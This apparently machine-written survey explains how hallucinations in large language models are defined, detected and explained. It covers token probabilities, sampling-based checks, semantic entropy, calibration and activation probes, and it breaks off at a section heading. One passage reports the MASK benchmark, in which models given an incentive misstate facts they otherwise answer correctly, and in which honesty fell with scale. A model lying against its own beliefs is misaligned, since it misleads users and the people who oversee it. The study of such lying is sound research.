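# Detecting hallucinations and explaining the outputs of large language models

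## What hallucination detectors and explanation methods try to measure

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and people use it to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and hold conversations. Some of what these models write is false or has no basis in the documents the user supplied. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. They are hard to detect partly because they usually read as smoothly as the rest of the text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, point to errors that even experts in medicine and law find hard to spot.

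An answer also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Two families of methods address these problems. Hallucination detectors score an answer, or part of one, for how likely it is to be false or unsupported. Explanation methods are meant to show what in the input, or in the model's internal computation, led to the answer.

### From prompt to text

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Within each layer, self-attention lets each token's list take in information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) identifies self-attention as the key innovation behind current models. The layer then transforms each list separately. The numbers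 in the lists at any layer are the model's activations. They change with the prompt, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

The last layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the model assigns 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.1 to everything else. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. It would pick "Sydney" in one run out of five. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" from 3.5 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer.

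Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. The probabilities concern wording, and the same process produces both true and false sentences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore describes false output as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed" in its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Training can make the problem worse by rewarding confident guesses.

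A model learns the rules that turn one list of numbers into the next during training, rather than having them written by programmers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." Explanation methods exist because of this lack of understanding.

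### Factual errors and ungrounded statements

"Hallucination" covers two failures, and establishing each takes different evidence. A factual error conflicts with facts about the world. An ungrounded statement lacks support in the documents the model was supposed to work from. Many statements fail in both ways, but either failure can occur alone.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give an example of a statement that is true but absent from the source. A user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model correctly names Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. She did finish a first version that year, but the reference text doesn't include the date, so a reader could not confirm it from that text alone.

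The opposite case can be seen with a hypothetical document from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) that dates Google's founding to 2001 instead of 1998. A model that repeats 2001 is fully grounded in the document but wrong, while one that answers 1998 is correct but contradicts the document. Whether the answer counts as a hallucination depends on which evidence the judge uses. Belikova and Rykov (2026) build this into their definitions in *Mycelium*, a study of the tests that researchers use for detectors. Under these definitions, a body of evidence may support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined, and different evidence may give a different verdict. For a summary of a patient's records, the obvious standard is the records themselves, whereas an answer to a trivia question with no document attached can only be checked against facts about the world.

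Papers define hallucination in different ways. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any text that the source document did not support. It called the hallucination intrinsic when the summary distorted the document's content, and extrinsic when it added something from outside the document. Zhang and colleagues also include cases where a model contradicts its own earlier text, such as an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, that refers to Adam Silver at the start and to his predecessor, Stern, at the end. They count claims that nobody can verify as well, but acknowledge that other researchers would not.

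"Faithfulness" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses it to mean staying true to the source text. Researchers who study explanations use it to mean staying true to the model's reasoning, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that many people confuse the two. It is simpler to use "groundedness" for support by a document and "faithfulness" only for explanations.

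NIST's main term is "confabulation" rather than "hallucination", and it means erroneous or false content that a system presents confidently. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. Some commenters on the guidance objected that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software. "Confabulation" has the same problem, since neuropsychologists use it for people who fill gaps in their memory with invented details, but it at least describes producing something rather than perceiving it.

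None of these words implies an intention to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is meant to make the receiver accept it as true, and an inaccuracy as a false belief. It counts whatever a model answers consistently to neutral questions as a belief, while acknowledging the dispute over whether models believe anything in the human sense. The test first gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, then asks about the same fact neutrally and compares the answers. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), which indicates that lying and error are different things. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly defines its hallucination rate as the chance of a false answer to an ordinary question, and its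 lying rate as the chance of a false answer when the model has an incentive to give one. A detection method that looks for signs of missing knowledge may therefore find none when a model has the right answer but writes a different one.

### What a detector produces and what it needs

A detector takes in an answer and returns a number, which by the usual convention is higher when a hallucination is more likely. The number may apply to the whole answer, to a passage within it, or to an atomic claim, meaning a single checkable statement extracted from the answer. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in chemistry" is wrong because her first prize was in physics. A score for the whole answer can only mark the sentence as suspect. A detector that works on passages can pick out "both in chemistry", and one that works on claims can score the birthplace,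 the year, the number of prizes and their subjects separately. Belikova and Rykov point out that one can combine the scores of claims or passages into a score for the answer, but a single score for the answer does not show where the error is.

Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only the prompt, the answer and sometimes further answers to the same prompt. White-box methods also use the model's token probabilities or activations. Companies that use another firm's model through an API generally cannot see its internals. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), they typically have the question, the response and often a source document. They could in principle sample more answers, but Marín considers this impractical at scale because the leading sampling methods need 5 to 20 generations per question. One workaround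 for the missing internals is to feed the finished text to a second model with public weights and read that model's activations. Belikova and Rykov caution that this replaces the original model's signal with another model's, and that researchers should report the substitution.

Black-box detectors also differ in the evidence they use. One may compare an answer with a supplied document, another may search for its own evidence, and a third may use none and check only whether repeated answers agree. All detectors, black-box or not, measure something that tends to accompany error: disagreement, low probability, a pattern in the activations, or a lack of support in some text. A detector fails when an error lacks the signal it measures. Marín gives the example of a method that represents the question and the answer as points in space and examines the direction from one to the other. The software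 that assigns the points places texts with similar vocabulary and phrasing close together, whether they are true or false. The directions from a question about the capital of Australia to "Sydney" and to "Canberra" are therefore practically the same, and the method cannot tell the wrong answer from the right one. Marín has test results that support this explanation but no general proof, and offers it as a working hypothesis.

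Researchers most often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a detector scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

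AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but a working system also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector flags the answers scored 0.9 and 0.6, so it catches one error, misses the other and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches both errors and raises the same false alarm. AUROC also doesn't reflect the base rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong. If each right answer in the example were replaced with a hundred that had the same score, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the threshold of 0.35 would flag 102 answers, 100 of which would be right.

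### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations of a model's output take several forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, studies three: highlights, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most; free-text explanations; and the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Other researchers try to describe the model's internal computation.

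An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the output, and plausible to the extent that a person finds it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates the difference with an imagined model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. The model's explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, and a physician who finds these medically sensible accepts the prediction. But the prediction is based on the number of days since the patient's last visit, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that cited the days since the last visit would be faithful, though no physician would find it a plausible reason for a diagnosis. It would also be far more useful, because it would show that the model is unfit for the job.

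Cases of the second kind occur in real models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reverse-engineered three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, like a coiled spring. The helix has a strong causal role in addition, and they propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices. Few people would recognise this as a way of adding. If such a model's explanation described adding the units and carrying the one, readers would accept it, but on this evidence it would mislead them about how the model adds.

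Agarwal and colleagues think plausibility sometimes matters more than faithfulness. For example, a student who asks for the value of 5! (the product 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) wants to see the multiplication, and gains nothing from learning that the model may have memorised 120. This is a fair point about teaching, but the student wants an explanation of the mathematics, not of the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility and faithfulness scores across several models and two sets of questions. It found a positive correlation, but urges caution because the sample was small. A plausible explanation may well be faithful, but its plausibility isn't enough to establish that.

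Testing an explanation's faithfulness is harder than testing a detector, because researchers can check a detector's scores against known facts but have no known causes of an output to check an explanation against. White-box access lets them read every activation, but these billions of numbers don't by themselves show why the model produced the output. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation highlights and checking whether the model becomes less confident in its answer. Sun notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary from one task or model to another.

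### Two questions about one answer

Detectors estimate whether an answer can be trusted, while explanation methods try to identify what produced it. Knowing one is not enough to work out the other. In the example of the document with the wrong founding date, a faithful explanation of the answer "2001" points to the sentence in the document, and the explanation is correct even though the answer is false. A detector that checks facts may give the same answer a score of 0.9, but the score doesn't identify the sentence that caused the mistake. For some patients, the epilepsy model's prediction will happen to be right, so there is no error for a detector to find, even though the prediction came from the appointment calendar.

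Hallucination detection and explanation also overlap when a model explains its own answer. NIST warns that a system's output may include invented logic or citations that purport to justify the answer, and that these can lead people to trust it when they should not. A detector can check whether the cited works exist and whether each step is true. But a model can write steps that are all true and yet played no part in producing the answer, which makes the explanation unfaithful.

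## Detecting errors from the model's uncertainty and repeated answers

A detector can work without any document or outside source of facts if the model's own output shows signs of uncertainty. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model assigns a high probability to "footballer" and a low one to "carpenter", probably because its training text mentions Messi often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and whichever one the model outputs will probably be wrong. Several methods try to measure this spread. Those that need the least computation read probabilities the model has already computed, while those that need the most generate ten or twenty further answers and compare their meanings.

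### Token probabilities

The simplest score uses only the probability that the model gave to each of the answer's tokens. For each token, the software computes −ln p, where p is the probability and ln is the natural logarithm. This value is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The answer's score is the mean over all its tokens. For example, if an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the values are 0.11, 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, and the mean is 0.68. Taking the mean instead of the sum keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long.

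Averaging over all the tokens in an answer can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance question whose correct answer is "December 15, 2022". The model's wrong answer differs only in the year, 2021, so most of its tokens are correct and may have high probabilities. One remedy is to score the answer by its least probable token, which gives 2.30 in the example above. Another is to include other probable tokens at each position in the score. On a set of finance and law questions, Pawar and colleagues raised the AUROC of one such score from 0.621 to 0.721 by recording the three most probable tokens at each position instead of one.

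Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but not every company that sells access to a model reveals them. They also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always gives Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so the probability of each version understates how certain the model is of the answer.

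### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a second prompt containing the question and the model's proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability that the model assigns to "(A)" is their measure, P(True), and a detector can use 1 − P(True) as its score. This takes one short computation after the answer is generated and still requires access to token probabilities.

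Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the prompt contained no worked examples, its P(True) values were mostly close to 50% and poorly matched the actual rate of correct answers. Adding examples helped. The task is hard because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible. Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own.

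Kadavath and colleagues got better results by showing the model several of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them. In one example, they listed five sampled answers to the question of who was the third president of the United States (James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington, and Thomas Jefferson twice), then asked the model whether Monroe was correct. The list improved performance on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with computer code and long mathematical solutions. It also requires generating five answers instead of one, which removes much of the method's advantage in computation.

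### Comparing sampled answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues, checks each sentence of an answer against each of a set of other answers sampled for the same prompt. It does not need the model's probabilities. The method is based on the assumption that a model will repeat facts it has learned and vary those it makes up.

The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate prompts a language model to say whether a given sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all samples, so 14 "no" answers and six "yes" answers give a score of 0.7. Another method, which takes less computation, uses a small classifier to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence. The crudest counts words and flags a sentence if it contains a word that rarely appears in the samples.

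For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained errors. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the base rate. Because errors were so common, random scoring would get 72.96 out of 100. The prompting version scored 93.42, the classifier 92.50, word counts 85.63 and mean token probability 83.21, but the high base rate makes these figures look better than they are. On a harder task, finding the seriously wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not wholly invented, random scoring would get 29.72 and the prompting version scored 53.19.

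Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-3's probabilities with a second model's. Mean token probability from LLaMA-30B scored 75.43 on GPT-3's text, barely above chance. They suggest that models differ in style, so one model may give a low probability to ordinary wording from another.

SelfCheckGPT requires a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples took about 160 comparisons per passage, in addition to generating the samples. Fewer samples may work nearly as well. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and human judgements fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

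### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, so they go into one group. "She was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "She was born in Warsaw", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one, so the two are put in separate groups.

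The language model that makes these judgements is given the question as well as the answers, because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. Ten answers that all agree require nine comparisons, and ten that all differ require 45. Each comparison tests for entailment in up to two directions.

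The software then computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. The standard version estimates p(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

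Suppose six of ten sampled answers share one meaning, three share another, and one has a third. The discrete version gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the only term is 1 × ln 1 and the entropy is 0. Ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detectors, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which turns 0.90 into 0.39.

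Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few errors when given them. For each question, they generated ten answers to compute the entropy and one at low temperature, whose correctness the detector had to predict. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed from token sequences without grouping by meaning. The gap of about 0.10 between the two entropies suggests that grouping by meaning is worth the extra computation, at least for answers of a sentence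 or so.

Longer answers must first be split into individual claims, since two biographies of the same person may differ only because one covers family and the other career. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 factual claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of these answers and the original claim together. The entropy scores again ranked true and false claims better than P(True) or asking the model directly, though the test was small.

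### Later results on reliability and cost

Semantic entropy did much worse in a 2026 test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY recorded AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions and documents. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the hallucinated answers had an entropy of 0 because their samples all fell into one group.

The BNY team grouped answers differently from the original method, so these results don't show that the original has stopped working. Instead of testing entailment, the team converted each answer into a list of numbers and treated two answers as equivalent if their lists were similar enough. Two sentences that differ in a single figure can easily pass that test. A variant that uses the degree of similarity without grouping answers raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques.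 Much of the loss in performance on these two sets therefore came from grouping the answers, not from a lack of variation in them.

Simple substitutes can also match semantic entropy when answers are short. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested small models that can run on a phone or laptop. On 200 trivia questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B, a count of overlapping words had an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.691 for semantic entropy. The confidence intervals overlapped, so this doesn't establish that counting words is better. But it makes the extra computation for entailment checks hard to justify on one-word answers, where agreement in wording is nearly the same as agreement in meaning.

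Generating the samples usually takes a large share of the computation. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that gathering the evidence for a score often took up most of the computation. Pawar and colleagues tried between three and 20 samples and got the best average results with ten, although the best number varied by dataset. Their most consistent detector combined semantic entropy with token probabilities from the same samples. It came within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20 of 26 comparisons, but needed answers that people or another model had already labelled as right or wrong. One way to reduce the computation, described in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), is to train a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations.

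### When the model repeats the same error

All the methods that compare samples treat agreement as a sign of correctness. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for errors that change with the random choices made in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar said the method would not catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

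Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They drew 15 samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly and called the error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. They then built one test for the errors that repeated and another for those that varied. Both tests had the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

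| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. Its scores below 0.5 on repeated errors are expected. These errors have an entropy at or near 0, so correct answers can hardly have a lower entropy, and they will often have a higher one because models also vary some of their correct answers. P(True) did somewhat better on repeated errors, perhaps because it doesn't depend on disagreement between samples.

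How common such errors are depends on the model, the questions and the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations word for word in all ten samples. *HACK* (2025) looked only at wrong answers to questions where the model had the relevant knowledge, and classed between 9% and 43% of them as highly certain. When Tan and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but made repeated errors about as often as smaller models or slightly more often. If this pattern continues, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

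One remedy, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning*, trains the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that disagreement becomes visible. Another is to consult a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Rewording the question may also help. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from those that recur under every phrasing. It uses "confabulation" for the recurring kind, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors that vary.

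Long answers have a related problem. A model continues from what it has already written, so one false claim may lead naturally to others that show little uncertainty. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, computed semantic entropy for false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. It was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a run. The later claims were also nearly four times as numerous, so a detector with a single threshold may catch the start of a run and miss most of what follows.

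### When several answers are right

Entropy can be high even when the model has made no mistake. Pawar and colleagues cite the question of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The number depends on the jurisdiction, so the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15. If a model gives these four answers equally often, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, although all of them are correct. The example in which ten answers split six, three and one had an entropy of only 0.90 nats, so it would seem more reliable even if all ten answers were wrong.

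Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Semantic entropy adds the two. Pawar and colleagues tried a score designed to isolate the epistemic part. On a set of ambiguous questions answered by GPT-5.4, it reached an AUROC of 0.615, no better than the 0.623 of ordinary semantic entropy.

Strict grouping also causes false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues found a case in which a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method treated the answers as having two different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

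Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't reliably solve either problem. Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 for their combined detector. The extra variation helped on questions that require several facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71. On ambiguous questions, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46, so the detector no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

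### Calibration and stated confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it can be read as the probability that an answer is correct, so that 80% of answers given 80% confidence are correct. An entropy of 0.90 nats can't be read this way. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.10.

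A well-calibrated confidence score can still be bad at detecting errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve perfect calibration by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has a calibration error of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. Conversely, a detector that gives every correct answer a confidence of 99% and every wrong answer 98% has an AUROC of 1.0 but is poorly calibrated.

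The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. The model whose confidence is always 70% scores 0.21.

Training can disturb calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt showed lettered options. But versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, appeared badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. When there are two options, such as true and false, this adjustment changes the probabilities but not the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the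 same.

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model to write one, such as "85%", because this needs no access to token probabilities and no further samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that these figures can be more informative than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. But the same review reports that the figures are systematically overconfident and vary greatly with the wording of the request, and that no wording works best everywhere.

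Small models often state confidence levels that are useless for detecting errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that uncertainty computed from token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models by Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

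Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A confidence threshold chosen on easy questions will therefore let through too many errors on hard ones. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. Li and colleagues likewise found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly with the model and the task. Stated confidence can serve as a first filter that takes little compute for a particular use, but only after someone has tested it on that model with questions of the same kind and difficulty.

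## Detecting errors from the model's internal activations

When a model gives the same false answer every time, comparing its answers doesn't reveal the error, but its activations may still differ from those that accompany a correct answer. A probe is a small classifier used to detect such a difference. It adds little computation and can score an answer while the model is still writing it. Researchers disagree about whether probes detect falsehood itself or something that often accompanies it, such as an unfamiliar subject.

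### Building a probe

Researchers first collect answers from a model and label each one right or wrong. They then run the answers through the model and save the activations at one layer, either for a single token or averaged over several. In Llama-2-7B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers per answer. A logistic classifier converts the list, h, into a probability p that the answer is wrong:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

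The weight vector w has one weight for each number in h. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a number p between 0 and 1. If h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.6, the total would be 1.5 and p about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The researchers then use labelled answers held back from training to choose a threshold, such as the value of p that flags 10% of the right answers.

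The probe's weight vector is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as activations move along it. This direction separates right from wrong answers in the training data, but it may not cause the model's errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Probes detected errors better than chance in the larger models, but pushing activations along the probe's direction did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven.

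The best layer for detecting errors varies between models. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) got the best results from layers 13–18 of 32 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and from layers 19–25 of 28 in a Qwen model. The last layers are usually worse, probably because they mostly serve to predict the next token.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can also memorise its training responses. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained one on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the passages of each response that the source documents did not support. The probe's AUROC was 0.9995 on the training responses but only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each list of activations to 512 numbers before training raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.89. Penalising large weights more heavily worked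 about as well.

### From single sentences to long answers

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, an early probe that used a small neural network instead of a logistic classifier. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, making most of the false ones by swapping in a value from elsewhere in a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. Half the sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The probe's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7B directly whether sentences were true, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%.

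The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated. Its best accuracy was 64%, because it rated too many sentences as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The probe's scores therefore transferred to the new text better than its original threshold did.

SAPLMA classifies each sentence as a whole, but a long answer may mix dozens of correct and invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than false claims, because an entity has a clear start and end in the text. Checking a claim requires waiting for the sentence to end and usually rewording it, so the result no longer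 lines up with particular tokens.

To get training labels, Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers to requests for biographies, legal cases, references and other factual material. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then picked out the entities and marked each as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so a real but obscure name could be labeled hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with the labels for 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test on text with 904 planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

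Each entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training gradually shifts towards the same rule, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. The researchers also trained a version with LoRA, a technique that adds small adjustable parts to the model's layers. This version detects more errors but can change what the model writes. To limit this, they added a penalty for departing from the original output. The table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

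| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The researchers had to adapt semantic entropy to long answers, so the comparison there may favour the probes. Probes also don't always perform best on short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty in the next-token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.94 on trivia, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

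In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained on long answers transferred better to short answers than the reverse. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on trivia questions. Probes trained only on trivia remained about 0.10 behind specialised probes on long answers, however many training examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

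Even the best probe found only 72% of the invented entities in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Using probe scores to stop the model from answering reduced hallucinations meaningfully but blocked about half of the correct answers. The method is also not designed to detect false relationships between real things, such as a claim that a real scientist won a real prize they never won.

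More complex probes may help a little. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports that a small neural network raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers by Qwen2.5-7B. But the paper's table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which suggests a reporting error. At a 10% false alarm rate, the share of hallucinations found rose only from 69% to 70%.

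### Predicting semantic entropy

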